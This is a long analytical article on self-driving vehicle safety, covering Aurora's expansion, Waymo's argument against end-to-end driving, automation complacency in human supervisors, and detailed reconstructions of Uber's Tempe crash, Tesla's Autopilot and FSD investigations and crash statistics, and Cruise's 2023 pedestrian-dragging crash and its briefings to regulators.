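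Going slowly is expensive. Transport Topics' *Aurora Prepares for Pivotal Launches as Losses Continue in Q3* reports that Aurora lost $201 million in the third quarter of 2025. The company had five driverless trucks in regular service around that time. Aurora has widened its operating domain in steps. FreightWaves' *Aurora expands driverless routes to El Paso* reports that the company expected to finish validating its system for rain and heavy wind with its January 2026 software.

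Aurora turned to trucks from another manufacturer, International, to run without observers. According to Heavy Duty Trucking, it would do so only once the safety case for the new trucks was "closed". A safety case is closed when the company judges that the evidence supports every claim in it, so Aurora makes this decision too.

Aurora unveiled its second-generation autonomous trucks on 22 July 2026 and plans to have 200 autonomous trucks by the end of the year (Transport Topics, *Aurora unveils its second-generation autonomous trucks*). If Aurora goes from five trucks to 200 and each drives as far as before, its software will have to fail dangerously one-fortieth as often per mile to keep the total number of dangerous failures from rising. Aurora will send someone to any truck that has a blown tyre. On 28 July, Paccar's chief executive said that the company still did not plan to remove drivers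 from its autonomous trucks.

### The case for a faster route

Tesla, Wayve and Waabi think they can avoid much of this work by using newer AI. All three are developing end-to-end systems, in which one neural network turns raw sensor data into driving commands. Tesla also relies on cameras alone.

Proponents of a single network argue that separate components discard information. A pedestrian detector may tell the planner that a person is 20 metres away but not that she is looking at her phone. A single network can use any detail that helps it drive, including details no engineer thought of, and it should improve as the developer adds data and computing power. Waymo's history supports part of this argument. It once had separate models for tasks such as detecting pedestrians and reading traffic lights, but replaced them with a few large ones because maintaining them all had become too hard.

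Supporters of the faster route also point to how much data customers' cars can provide. If an event happens once every 10 million miles, a fleet driving 3 million miles a day, as Tesla's did in 2016, will encounter it about twice a week. A fleet driving 3 million miles a week will encounter it about once every three weeks. A network that generalises well would need fewer such encounters.

Cameras are cheap enough to fit to every car a company sells, and people already drive mainly by sight. A car that doesn't need a detailed map can also start work in a new city before anyone has mapped it. If this is right, Waymo is spending years and a great deal of money on protections that good enough software would make unnecessary.

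### Waymo's reply

Waymo published its *10 AI Lessons* in August 2026 partly to answer this argument. Srikanth Thirumalai, its vice president of onboard software, told Axios that even the best AI models still "hallucinate", and that a car cannot refresh and try again as a chatbot user can. He said Waymo had tried pure end-to-end systems and found they did not meet its safety standard at the scale of its service. He said its models' perception was much better with cameras, lidar and radar together than when engineers removed one or more of them.

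Like developers that prioritize fast deployment, Waymo trains its driving model end to end, but the model also produces intermediate results that other software can read, such as the objects around the car and the layout of the road. A separate program then checks each proposed path against physical limits and traffic laws, and can reject it.

Waymo also uses a model, trained with Google's Gemini, that combines images with language to interpret rare scenes. If a vehicle is burning beside a clear lane, for example, the model can prompt the car to turn around. The model is too slow to steer, so a faster system handles immediate control.

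Waymo calls improving driver assistance until it can drive alone a "false summit", which Electrek's *Waymo takes a shot at Tesla's self-driving* reads as aimed at Tesla. Waymo argues that a supervising human handles situations the software would otherwise have to resolve. The cars that stalled during San Francisco's power cut are a good example. But Waymo itself drove about 270 autonomous miles for every driverless one before it opened to the public, so supervised driving clearly taught it a lot. Its argument is better evidence that developers shouldn't skip the driverless stage than that Tesla's route cannot succeed.

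Waymo also has a commercial interest in this argument. Axios points out that the standards Waymo wants regulators and the industry to adopt favour a company with years of testing behind it. If regulators required lidar, detailed maps and a long driverless record, newer companies would need years to catch up.

The post gives no figures for how much worse Waymo's cars drive without lidar or maps. Waymo's 200 million miles are good evidence that the expensive approach can work. But because the cars that drove them had both lidar and maps, those miles are little evidence of whether a cheaper approach can work.

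Waymo has a more convincing explanation of how a developer can find out whether its system is safe. Mistakes in a pure end-to-end network are harder to trace, so engineers have to rely more on simulation and miles driven. A large fleet of customers' cars can supply those miles, but only with human drivers supervising the system.

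## Relying on a human to catch the software's mistakes

A human supervisor lets a developer put software on public roads before it is safe enough to drive alone. This works well while the software makes a mistake every few minutes, because the supervisor expects the next one. When mistakes come once a year, the supervisor has usually stopped expecting them, so each one is more likely to end in a crash.

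### Why attention fades

Suppose a commuter drives 10,000 miles a year with a driver assistance system that gradually improves. The table is based on the assumptions that she misses a larger share of the system's dangerous errors as they become rarer, and that every error she misses causes a crash.

| Miles between dangerous errors | How often she meets one | Share she misses | Miles between crashes |
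|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | Twice a week | 1 in 1,000 | 100,000 |
| 1,000 | Ten times a year | 1 in 100 | 100,000 |
| 10,000 | Once a year | 1 in 10 | 100,000 |
| 100,000 | Once in ten years | 1 in 2 | 200,000 |

In a hypothetical example, the software improves from 100 to 10,000 miles between errors, but the car crashes just as often because the human driver misses a 100 times larger share of the errors. Even at 100,000 miles between errors, the car crashes more often than the average American vehicle, which goes about 300,000 miles between police-reported crashes. The shares of missed errors are invented, and real drivers may lose attention more slowly, but research supports the general pattern that drivers pay less attention as errors become rarer.

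People monitor an automated system less carefully than they should because it seldom fails, an effect psychologists call automation complacency. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, summarised the research in its report on Uber's fatal crash in Tempe, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). According to the report, researchers have found complacency in people who monitor simulated industrial systems and in air traffic control. People also detect failures less reliably when a system rarely fails.

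A supervisor whose attention has drifted needs time to recover it. The Arkansas Democrat-Gazette (2017) reported that when Stanford University scientists made drivers stop playing a smartphone game and return to driving, most needed more than five seconds to regain control of the car. Waymo's *Why we’re aiming for fully self-driving vehicles* (2015) cites a Virginia Tech study in which drivers needed five to eight seconds, and an NHTSA study in which some participants took up to 17 seconds to respond to an alert and take over.

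At 65 miles per hour, a car covers about 145 metres in five seconds and nearly 500 metres in 17. The participants in the NHTSA study received an alert, but a system that has mistaken a parked fire engine for empty road detects no problem, so it can't warn the driver.

### Google's commuters

Google discovered the problem with its own employees. According to Gulf Times' *Google ditches autopilot driving feature after test user napped behind wheel*, the company had seen automated highway driving as a quick way to bring a product to market. In the autumn of 2012 it lent self-driving Lexus cars to volunteers from outside the project for their commutes. They drove to the freeway themselves, merged, settled into a lane and switched the system on. Google told them the technology was at an early stage and they had to pay attention the whole time. They signed forms promising to do so and knew they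 were on camera.

The volunteers liked the system. One woman found she had the energy to exercise and cook dinner after work. But Waymo also recounts that a man traveling at 65 miles per hour turned around to search the back seat for his laptop so he could charge his phone. Other footage showed people putting on makeup and one person asleep.

John Krafcik, then Waymo's chief executive, showed some of the videos to reporters in 2017 and called the findings "pretty scary". Arab News' *Google ditched autopilot driving feature after test user napped behind wheel* quotes him as saying that people struggled to take over because they had "lost contextual awareness". A driver who looks up from a phone may grab the wheel within a second and still not know that a motorcycle is beside her. Krafcik said that a couple of days after the napping incident, Google decided to work only on cars that needed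 no human driver.

This is Google's own account of a decision that also suited its later business, and it doesn't include how many of the volunteers stopped paying attention. Google also wanted to serve people who cannot drive. But it gave up a product it could probably have sold years before a robotaxi, which suggests it took the videos seriously. The volunteers also had more reason to behave than most customers would, since their employer was filming them.

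### Tempe, second by second

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car was on its second lap of an 11.2-mile loop through Tempe. The car was a Volvo XC90 fitted with Uber's automated driving system, and a safety driver, whom Uber called an operator, sat alone at the wheel. Elaine Herzberg, 49, was pushing a bicycle across the road about 115 metres from the nearest crosswalk. The NTSB reconstructed the events from the car's data and cameras.

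| Seconds before impact | The software | The operator |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | Had not yet detected Herzberg | Looked down towards her phone |
| 5.6 | Detected her by radar and labelled her a vehicle outside the car's path | Looking down |
| 5.2 | Labelled her "other" and predicted that she would stay still | Looking down |
| 4.2 | Labelled her a vehicle, standing still | Looking down |
| 3.9 | Predicted that the "vehicle" would drive along the next lane | Looking down |
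| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switched several times between "vehicle" and "other" | Looking down |
| 2.6 | Labelled her a bicycle, standing still | Looking down |
| 2.5 | Predicted that the "bicycle" would ride along the next lane | Looking down |
| 1.5 | Labelled her "other", partly in the car's lane, and planned to steer around her | Looking down |
| 1.2 | Labelled her a bicycle in the car's path, recognised an emergency and began a one-second delay | Looked up at about 1 second |
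| 0.2 | Ended the delay, sounded an alert and planned to slow down gradually | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Disengaged | Began to steer left |

The car hit Herzberg at 39 miles per hour and killed her. The operator braked 0.7 seconds later.

The sensors detected Herzberg when she was still more than 100 metres away and kept tracking her. But the software discarded an object's past positions whenever it changed the object's label. It kept relabelling Herzberg as she walked steadily across the road, and each time it treated her as a new object that had not yet moved. Whenever it kept one label long enough to collect a few positions, it predicted that she would travel along her lane as traffic does.

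The software also made no allowance for people who cross outside crosswalks. It could predict such a crossing from a person's movements only if it had consistently labelled that person a pedestrian, and it never gave Herzberg that label. Uber's cars had driven this route about 50,000 times, and the company's operators told investigators that they routinely encountered jaywalkers.

### The second of delay and the disabled brake

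Uber designed the one-second delay because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake hard. When avoiding a collision required braking harder than 7 metres per second squared, or more abruptly than Uber allowed, the software waited a second. In that time it could check the hazard again or the operator could take over, but it didn't alert the operator when the wait began. If the permitted braking could no longer prevent the crash after that second, the software sounded an alert and slowed the car gently, because Uber had not designed it to brake hard just to soften an impact.

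The delay probably mattered less than it seems. The car was about 22 metres from Herzberg when the software detected the emergency. If it had braked immediately, within Uber's limit on how abruptly the brakes could engage, it would still have hit her at more than 30 miles per hour. With the looser limit that Uber adopted after the crash, it would have hit her at a little over 20. The software had already lost more than four seconds to the labelling fault before it detected the emergency.

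The Volvo also had its own automatic emergency brake, which could detect pedestrians. Uber's system switched it off because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and the car could not resolve conflicting brake commands. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of Herzberg's walk. Its brake would have engaged 1.4 seconds before impact and prevented the collision in 17 of them, mostly by giving her time to walk clear. In the other three, the car would have hit her at less than 10 miles per hour.

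Volvo stood to benefit from that result, assumed perfect sensors, and had designed the pedestrian feature for speeds up to 43 miles per hour, slightly below the car's speed. But Thatcham Research, a British testing organisation, re-created the crash on a track with a dummy and a bicycle, and an ordinary XC90 either avoided the dummy or slowed considerably before hitting it. So the XC90 sold to the public offered better protection against hitting a pedestrian than Uber's test car did.

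### The operator and her employer

The operator was streaming a television show on her phone for the whole trip. She spent 34 percent of the time the car was moving on public roads looking down. On the first lap, on the same stretch of road, she had looked down for 26.5 seconds straight. She told investigators that she had been using the car's tablet just before the crash, but her account was inconsistent with the tablet's data. The NTSB calculated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to see Herzberg and start to respond, which would probably have been enough to avoid the crash or make it less severe.

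By then she had completed the route 73 times in autonomous mode. The software must have handled almost all of that driving, and experience like that makes people complacent.

Uber knew that its software was unfinished and relied on the operator to make up for its faults, but it did little to make sure she was watching. Until autumn 2017, each car carried two people, one to watch the road and one to record events on a laptop. Uber then replaced the laptop with a simpler tablet and removed the second person so that it could run more cars. Other companies, such as Cruise, used two people, according to Fortune (2019).

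A colleague in the passenger seat would probably have discouraged the driver from watching television, since very few people would do that at work with a colleague sitting next to them. The colleague could not have watched the road the whole time, because that person also had a screen to look at.

Uber had also installed a camera that filmed the operator, but supervisors rarely looked at the recordings. Between April 2017 and February 2018, the company caught 18 operators who had broken its ban on phones, through occasional checks that were usually prompted by a report. It fired nine and retrained nine. Investigators found no sign that anyone had reviewed this operator's recordings before the crash. Uber's self-driving unit had more than 1,000 employees but no safety division, no formal safety plan and no manager who worked only on the risks of testing.

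The NTSB named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause. The contributing factors it listed were Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight and lack of measures against complacency; Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs; and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing. Ranking the operator's failure above Uber's seems too kind to Uber, because the same investigators wrote that humans are "very poor" at monitoring automation for failures, so an employer should expect lapses and plan for them. The software's faults are the easiest to excuse, since developers run road tests partly to find them, but Uber's decisions left one bored person as the only protection against those faults.

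### What followed for Uber

Uber stopped all its road tests the next day, and Arizona's governor suspended the company's permission to test there a week later. Uber closed the Tempe operation in May and laid off the operator. It resumed testing in December 2018 on a one-mile loop near its Pittsburgh headquarters, at no more than 25 miles per hour, with two people in each car and live monitoring of their attention.

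Uber also changed the software to keep an object's past positions when its label changed, account for jaywalking, and brake in an emergency without the delay. It solved the radar conflict by moving its radars to another frequency, so Volvo's emergency brake could stay on. In a simulation of the crash, the new software braked more than four seconds before the point of impact. But Uber's engineers had rewritten the software with this crash in mind, so the simulation doesn't show how the car would have handled a different pedestrian.

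Uber had removed the second operator to collect autonomous miles faster. The fixes then took nine months, during which it collected no autonomous miles on public roads. In December 2020, Uber agreed to sell the unit.

### Autopilot in customers' hands

Uber's operator had three weeks of training, a fixed route and an employer who could have checked on her. Tesla has sold driver assistance to people with none of these, and improved the software while they used it. Its Autopilot maintains a car's speed, distance from the vehicle ahead and position in the lane.

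NHTSA began investigating Autopilot in August 2021, after 11 crashes at scenes where emergency vehicles had stopped. By the time it closed the investigation in April 2024, it had reviewed 956 crashes. That number, which news reports often gave alone, includes every crash in which someone initially alleged that Autopilot was in use. NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) sorts them as follows.

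| What happened | Crashes | Fatal crashes |
|---|---|---|
| The front of the Tesla hit a vehicle, person or object in its path | 211 | 13 |
| The car lost grip, for example on a wet road | 145 | 0 |
| The driver switched off the automatic steering, apparently without meaning to | 111 | 0 |
| The car was using a test version of Full Self-Driving | 75 | 1 |
| Another vehicle was at fault | 165 | 4 |
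| Autopilot was not fully engaged or had nothing to do with the crash | 81 | 7 |
| NHTSA had too little information to judge | 131 | 4 |
| Other | 37 | 0 |

The 13 fatal frontal crashes killed 14 people. In its closing summary, NHTSA counted at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable driver misuse apparently played a role.

The frontal crashes are the best evidence of whether drivers were paying attention. NHTSA could determine how long the hazard had been visible in 109 of them. In 59 it had been visible for at least five seconds, and in 19 of those for more than ten. Among 135 crashes where the agency could determine how the driver reacted, 82 percent of the drivers braked less than a second before impact or not at all. In a fatal crash in Warrenton, Virginia, in July 2023, a Model Y on a rural highway hit the side of a tractor-trailer turning across its path. NHTSA concluded that an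 attentive driver would have seen the truck in time.

In the other 50 of the 109 crashes, the hazard was visible for less than five seconds, so only a driver who was already watching could have helped. Most drivers in the Stanford research needed more than five seconds to regain control, which would have been too late even if an alarm had sounded the instant the hazard appeared.

The drivers in these crashes had satisfied Tesla's checks that they were paying attention. NHTSA called Tesla an "industry outlier" because it combined weak checks with a system that drivers could use in a wide range of places. The agency also criticised Autopilot for resisting when drivers nudged the wheel and then switching its steering off, which can discourage them from taking part in the driving. In the other makers' cars that it tested, the assistance resumed by itself after a nudge. Some Tesla drivers apparently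 didn't notice that the steering had switched off. In 43 of the 55 such crashes that the agency studied in detail, the car crashed less than five seconds after the driver had overridden the steering.

These counts show that many owners supervised Autopilot badly, in a way Google had seen in its own employees years before. They can't establish whether Autopilot makes driving more or less dangerous overall, because NHTSA examined crashes and not the occasions when an attentive driver stepped in.

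### The recall and the inquiry into it

NHTSA presented its concerns to Tesla in meetings that began on 16 October 2023, according to NHTSA's *Information Request ID RQ24009* (2024). On 12 December, Tesla recalled 2,031,220 cars, every model it had built with any version of Autopilot, although it didn't accept the agency's analysis. According to Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* (2026), the remedy was an over-the-air update that made visual alerts more prominent, made the automatic steering simpler to switch on and off, and added checks on the driver. The update also let Tesla suspend the feature for drivers who repeatedly failed to pay attention.

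NHTSA closed its investigation and immediately opened another into whether the recall had worked. It listed 20 crashes, none with a reported injury. IoT World Today's *Tesla Faces New Probe Into Autopilot Recall* reports that the agency also disliked that owners had to opt in to part of the remedy and could easily reverse it. The owners who find the warnings annoying are probably the ones who most need them and are most likely to turn them off.

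Twenty crashes among two million cars after the update show that it didn't eliminate the problem. That count isn't enough to determine whether the update reduced the problem, which would also require knowing how many miles the cars drove with Autopilot before and after it, and how many crashes went unreported.

Courts have also had to divide responsibility between driver and manufacturer. In August 2025, a Florida jury found the driver mostly responsible for a 2019 Autopilot crash that killed Naibel Benavides, but it assigned 33 percent of the responsibility to Tesla, which faced damages of about $243 million. Digital Trends reports that a federal judge upheld the verdict in February 2026. Dividing responsibility seems right in principle, since a driver can be careless and a manufacturer can have made that carelessness more likely.

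NHTSA described a "critical safety gap" between what drivers expected of Autopilot and what the system could do, as quoted by The Washington Times (2024). It thought the name was part of the problem, because "Autopilot" suggests that the driver isn't in control. Other carmakers use words such as "assist".

### Full Self-Driving (Supervised)

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, also handles city streets, turns and traffic lights, but it is still a driver-assistance system. Owners in the United States can subscribe for $99 a month. Because FSD does more of the driving than Autopilot, the driver supervising it has less to do, and its remaining mistakes can happen at intersections, where there is little time to react.

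In late 2026, NHTSA had two large FSD investigations under way. In one, the agency is examining whether the software detects when glare, dust or something else in the air has degraded the cameras' view, and whether it then warns the driver properly. NHTSA opened the case in October 2024 after four crashes, covering about 2.4 million cars. In March 2026, after nine crashes, one of them fatal, it upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, and the case now covers about 3.2 million cars. CNA's *US regulator ends probe into Tesla's 'actually smart summon' feature* notes that this stage typically precedes a potential recall.

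The other investigation, which NHTSA opened in October 2025, covers 2.88 million cars and concerns traffic violations such as running red lights and changing lanes into oncoming traffic. It started with 58 reports, including 14 crashes and 23 injuries, according to Xinhua's *美国将调查近290万辆“完全自动驾驶”特斯拉汽车* (2026). In six of the crashes, a Tesla entered an intersection on a red light and collided with another vehicle. A driver who expects the car to wait at a red light has perhaps a second or two to realise that it won't.

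The millions of cars in each case are all the cars with the feature, so these totals don't measure how often it fails. NHTSA also closes cases when it finds little harm. In April 2026 it closed an investigation of 2.59 million Teslas that owners can summon across a car park by phone, because the collisions were rare, happened at low speed and injured nobody, and because Tesla had updated the software.

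It is often hard to establish whether the driver or the software was in control. In July 2026, Campbell (2026) reported in *NTSB investigators confirm Tesla driver overrode Full Self-Driving system in fatal crash* that investigators had confirmed the driver overrode FSD in a fatal crash that year. On 13 October 2026, a Tesla drove past cones and flares into a closed section of Interstate 80 in Fairfield, California, and hit a parked patrol car, seriously injuring two officers. The driver reportedly told investigators that he had been asleep with FSD engaged, but a week later nobody had independently confirmed that the system was on.

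If the driver's account is true, the software didn't recognise that the road was closed, and the monitoring system didn't detect that he was asleep. Since 2024, Tesla has monitored drivers mainly with a cabin camera that tracks their face and eyes. According to Tesla's manual, this monitoring doesn't activate if something covers the camera, the light is poor, or sunglasses or a hat hide the driver's eyes. Digital Trends also mentions reports of owners who fooled the camera with dolls' heads, and a driver in British Columbia who was filmed in July 2026 wearing large sunglasses and apparently asleep at about 100 km/h.

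Tesla has also sent owners mixed messages. When someone asked Elon Musk in December 2025 whether drivers could text while using FSD, he replied, "Depending on context of surrounding traffic, yes". Texting while driving is illegal in nearly every American state, and Tesla's own instructions require constant attention.

### What Tesla's safety figures can show

Tesla publishes crash rates for FSD and argues that its safety benefit is "clear and undeniable". It compares these rates with those of manually driven Teslas, both with and without active safety features such as automatic braking, and with a US average that it estimates from government data.

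The most common objection to such figures is that drivers use assistance on easier roads. Suppose people crash 0.5 times per million miles on highways and 2 times per million on other roads, and an assistance system makes no difference. If 80 percent of the miles driven with the system are on highways, but only 30 percent of manual miles are, there will be 0.8 crashes per million miles with the system and 1.55 without it, which will make the system look almost twice as safe.

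Tesla reduces this problem by separating highways from other roads. The government data don't include that split, so Tesla estimates it from its own manually driven cars. FSD and manual miles can still differ within a category, because a driver may use FSD on a wide suburban avenue and take over in a snowstorm or a crowded car park.

Another objection is that Tesla counts its own crashes differently from those in the US average. For the US average, it counts the vehicles in crashes where at least one passenger vehicle needed a tow. Its own data come largely from crashes in which an airbag or similar device deployed, and only 18 percent of police-reported crashes involve an airbag deployment. If a Tesla hits a car that then needs a tow, but the Tesla's airbags don't deploy, the crash could add two vehicles to the national figure and none to Tesla's. In 2024, NHTSA found that Tesla also did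 not learn of every Autopilot crash, even severe ones, because a car may have no mobile signal or a broken antenna.

Some of the errors make Tesla look worse by comparison. The US average it uses divides those crashes by the miles of all vehicles, including heavy trucks, which makes the average crash rate look slightly lower. The comparison within Tesla's fleet is also much less vulnerable to these errors, because the same equipment records the crashes on both sides and misses the same kinds.

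That comparison also largely answers the objection that Teslas are newer and better equipped than the average American car, because Tesla can compare cars with the same active safety features. But it can't remove differences in when and where owners turn FSD on, or in which owners pay for it. The result also depends on which crashes Tesla attributes to FSD. A rule that counted only crashes with the system engaged at impact would exclude a crash in which the driver grabbed the wheel two seconds earlier.

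Tesla could settle much of this with an experiment. It could offer free months of FSD to randomly chosen owners, then compare all their driving, whether or not the system was on, to that of owners who didn't get the offer. Any difference would reflect how FSD affected the people who received it, including those who stopped paying attention.

A more basic limitation is that a human intervenes. If the within-fleet comparison is fair, a driver with FSD crashes less than a driver without it. This is plausible, since the software may catch some of the driver's lapses just as the driver catches some of the software's errors. A regulator deciding whether to allow supervised FSD should care about that benefit, but it would come from the human and the software together.

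Suppose drivers using FSD have one major crash every 5 million miles, and every crash follows a software error that the driver missed. The published record would be the same whether drivers catch 90 percent of the dangerous errors or 99 percent, but the software alone would crash every 500,000 miles in the first case and every 50,000 miles in the second.

A good record for supervised FSD could mean that the software rarely makes a dangerous mistake, or that millions of owners are still catching its mistakes. To find out which, Tesla would have to count how often drivers take over and simulate what the car would have done if they hadn't, as Waymo does with its safety drivers. Tesla would need those results before it took the human out of its robotaxis, and outsiders would need them to interpret the record.

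## Cruise's rapid expansion and its end

Cruise, General Motors' self-driving subsidiary, began a driverless ride service in San Francisco in September 2021 and had about 950 robotaxis two years later. On 2 October 2023, one of them ran over a woman whom a human driver had just hit, then dragged her along the street. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits three weeks later, and GM ended its robotaxi program in December 2024.

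### Growing over the city's objections

According to Fortune (2024), GM bought Cruise for $1.1 billion in early 2016 and hoped to offer cheaper rides than Uber and Lyft. Dan Ammann, a former Cruise chief executive, put the size of the market at $1.6 trillion. Cruise started charging for driverless rides in San Francisco in June 2022, according to a report by the law firm Quinn Emanuel that Cruise (2024) commissioned and made public. That September it obtained permits for Phoenix and began working towards a service in Austin, and it also looked at Nashville, Japan and Dubai. GM told its investors that Cruise aimed to deliver its services "as soon as possible", with safety as the "gating metric".

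San Francisco's fire, police and transport departments had a growing list of incidents in which Cruise's cars got in the way of emergency crews or blocked traffic. Some Cruise employees wanted fewer cars in parts of the city to reduce the risk of more. People who spoke to Fortune said that Kyle Vogt, then chief executive, dismissed the idea. He told staff that Cruise had to stand up to regulators the way Elon Musk does.

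A stalled robotaxi usually injures nobody, so stalls barely affect a crash rate. But the total number of stalls, which a fire department has to deal with, grows with the fleet. If each car blocks a street once a year, 50 cars will do it about once a week and 950 cars between two and three times a day.

In August 2023, after contentious hearings, the California Public Utilities Commission allowed Cruise to charge for driverless rides at all hours. Within days, a long line of Cruise cars stopped in the North Beach neighbourhood. A week after the approval, a Cruise car collided with a fire truck and its passenger was injured. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which issues the driving permits, then asked Cruise to halve its fleet, less than two weeks after the approval, according to a news report cited in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024).

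### Ten seconds at Fifth and Market

At 9:29 p.m. on 2 October, an empty Cruise car and a Nissan with a human driver were waiting side by side at a red light. When the light turned green, both drove towards a crosswalk on the far side of the junction. The engineering firm Exponent reconstructed what followed in a second report that Cruise commissioned.

| Seconds from impact | On the road | The Cruise car |
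|---|---|---|
| −7.9 | A woman enters the crosswalk against the signal | Predicts that she will clear its lane in time and keeps accelerating |
| −4.7 | She stops in the Nissan's lane because oncoming traffic blocks her way | Has predicted paths on which she and the Nissan could collide, but doesn't consider that possibility |
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits her at 22 mph without braking | Continues at 18 mph |
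| −2.0 | The Nissan carries her on its bonnet and roof | Loses track of her and then recognises her only intermittently |
| −0.8 | She lands in the Cruise car's lane, about 6.5 metres from where it will hit her | Does not brake |
| −0.25 | She is on the ground in its path | Detects that something is in the way, steers right and starts to brake |
| 0 | The car hits her at 19 mph and a front wheel runs over her | Records a collision on its side |
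| 1.8 | The car stops for less than a tenth of a second | Begins to pull over |
| 5.8 | The car is dragging her | Detects a mismatch in its wheel speeds and begins to stop |
| 8.8 | The car stops after dragging her about 20 feet | Has not recognised that anyone is underneath |

The Nissan's driver fled. The woman survived with severe injuries.

Exponent found no broken sensor and no code that failed to do what its programmers intended. The car worked as designed, but the design was inadequate, which is the kind of hazard ISO 21448 covers.

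### Whether the car could have avoided her

Cruise's staff thought it unreasonable to expect the software to predict that another car would throw a pedestrian into the Cruise car's lane. Exponent partly agreed, concluding that the collision might have been unavoidable even if the software had reacted when the Nissan hit her, and that a reasonable human driver probably couldn't have avoided it either.

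The first conclusion is hard to reconcile with Exponent's own measurements. When the Nissan hit her, the Cruise car was about 23 metres from where it later ran her over. At 17.6 miles per hour, a car braking hard (again at 7 metres per second squared) stops in less than 5 metres. If the Cruise car had started braking within half a second, it would have stopped about 15 metres before that point.

Exponent calculated that a human driver would have needed 2 to 3 seconds to respond and just over a second to brake, which is more than the 2.9 seconds available. But a braking car also takes longer to reach the pedestrian, so it makes more sense to compare distances. A driver who responded in 2 seconds would have stopped about 3 metres short of her, while one who took 3 seconds would have hit her at close to full speed. So some attentive drivers, but not all, would probably have avoided her.

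The software had tracked the pedestrian for more than half a minute and had predicted paths for her and the Nissan that were consistent with a collision. But it checked each path only against the Cruise car's own, so a crash between two other road users, even right beside the car, would not affect its plan. Koopman argues that the software should have treated a crash in the next lane as a warning in itself, because nobody can predict where the people involved will end up. He adds that the pedestrian might also have seen the Nissan coming and run back into the Cruise car's lane.

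If the car had waited until she landed in its lane, it could have avoided touching her only by commanding the brakes at that instant. Koopman is right that this was physically possible, but software needs some time to decide. If the decision had taken 0.2 seconds, the car would have hit her at roughly 11 miles per hour, assuming the same hard braking, instead of 18.6. The decision actually took about half a second, because the car no longer had a reliable track of her and reacted only once it detected that the space ahead was occupied.

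Koopman also criticises the car for speeding up from about 5.5 to 13.5 miles per hour while she was still crossing its lane. California law requires drivers to exercise due care near a pedestrian in a crosswalk and to slow down or take other action as necessary. Whether the car broke this law is debatable, since it correctly predicted that she would be out of its way. But a slower approach would have left it more room when things went wrong.

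### Why a manoeuvre meant to be safe did the harm

After a crash, a car that stays in a traffic lane can cause another crash or block an ambulance. Cruise therefore programmed its cars to pull over after some collisions and reach a minimal risk condition (a stable stop). If the software classified a collision as more severe, the car was supposed to make an emergency stop and stay where it was.

The car wrongly pulled over because its software misidentified where it had hit the pedestrian. The software determined the point of impact from what the lidar had tracked just before the collision. She was so low and so close to the front of the car that the car's body blocked the lidar's view of all but one raised leg, which pointed towards the next lane. The software therefore classified the collision as a side impact, which called for pulling over.

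Even then, the car should have stayed where it was, since it was already in the outermost lane, where the rules for pulling over allowed it to stop. But its map mislabelled the edge of that lane, so it moved to find a better place to stop. If either the collision software or the map had been right, the car would probably have stayed still.

The left-side cameras showed her legs the whole time, and the software briefly detected them but did not identify them as part of a person. The car stopped only because a wheel spun against her body and the software classified this as a mechanical problem. Otherwise the car could have kept going for up to 100 feet.

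Better lidar coverage or a corrected map would have prevented this dragging, but the rule itself was also dangerous. Cruise's collision rules treated any object other than a vehicle or something similarly large as a possible pedestrian. So the car drove off even though it assumed it might have just hit a person, and it didn't know where that person was. As Exponent acknowledged, an attentive human driver would have known there had been an impact and investigated before moving.

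Cruise's remote assistance staff in Arizona could see and hear what was happening within five seconds of the impact, but the car had started moving again in less than two. Koopman recommends a brief wait for remote help after a collision. On a city street, a ten-second wait would have barely inconvenienced the drivers behind. On a freeway, where a stopped car is in more danger, the choice would be harder. He suspects that criticism of Cruise's stranded cars encouraged its engineers to clear the lane quickly. This is speculation, but if he is right, Cruise's attempt to fix one reliability problem made a rarer one much worse.

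A safety driver would almost certainly have stopped the dragging, and Koopman thinks Cruise removed its safety drivers too early. A smaller driverless fleet would have had the same faults but taken longer to encounter them.

### The decision to keep driving

On the afternoon after the crash, Cruise's engineering and safety teams asked the company's leaders whether to ground the fleet until a quick fix could be developed. Vogt and the chief operating officer, Gil West, decided that one crash did not justify grounding the fleet, given the cars' overall record. Vogt reportedly called the crash an "edge case". Cruise's cars kept driving in California without safety drivers for another three weeks.

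The record he was relying on was too short to show whether Cruise's cars were more or less dangerous to pedestrians than human drivers on the same streets. Cruise said this was the first pedestrian injury in more than five million miles. One injury over that distance is compatible, at 95 percent confidence, with a true rate anywhere between one every 900,000 miles and one every 200 million.

Crashes of all kinds were common enough to be more informative. CleanTechnica (2023) published an analysis by an investor who had tried to make several companies' crash rates comparable with the national average for surface streets. Her chart showed one crash every 40,000 miles for Cruise, every 190,000 for human drivers and every 500,000 for Waymo. Cruise replied that most of its collisions happened at low speed and that it believed the human drivers were often at fault. It had also published its own,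 more favourable figures, which compared its cars with human ride-hail drivers in San Francisco and focused on fault and injury.

Cruise's objection partly weakens the comparison with human drivers, who often don't report minor bumps. It doesn't explain the twelvefold gap with Waymo as well, because Waymo, another robotaxi company, also had to report minor crashes. Some of that gap may be due to location, because Waymo also drove in the easier suburbs of Phoenix. The chart gave Cruise a good reason to expand more slowly, though it isn't strong enough evidence that Cruise's cars injured more people than human drivers would have.

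Vogt was probably right that an identical crash was unlikely in the next few weeks, but his engineers had identified a fault that could seriously injure anyone who ended up low on the ground in front of a Cruise car. By early November, Cruise had developed an update that would have kept the car still. Grounding the fleet until then would have cost the company about a month of fares.

### What Cruise told the regulators

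The crash and the company's account of it were separate failures. At 3:45 the next morning, a Cruise engineer posted in an internal chat that the car appeared to have moved with the woman underneath it. More than 100 employees knew about the dragging before Cruise briefed any regulator that day. Notes from a meeting to prepare for the NHTSA briefing describe the dragging as the "biggest issue".

Cruise planned to play a 45-second video of the crash without describing it, then answer questions. But the internet connection kept failing during the briefings for NHTSA, the DMV and the mayor's office, and nobody from Cruise mentioned the dragging. San Francisco's police, fire and transport officials saw the same video that afternoon over a working connection, noticed the dragging and asked about it.

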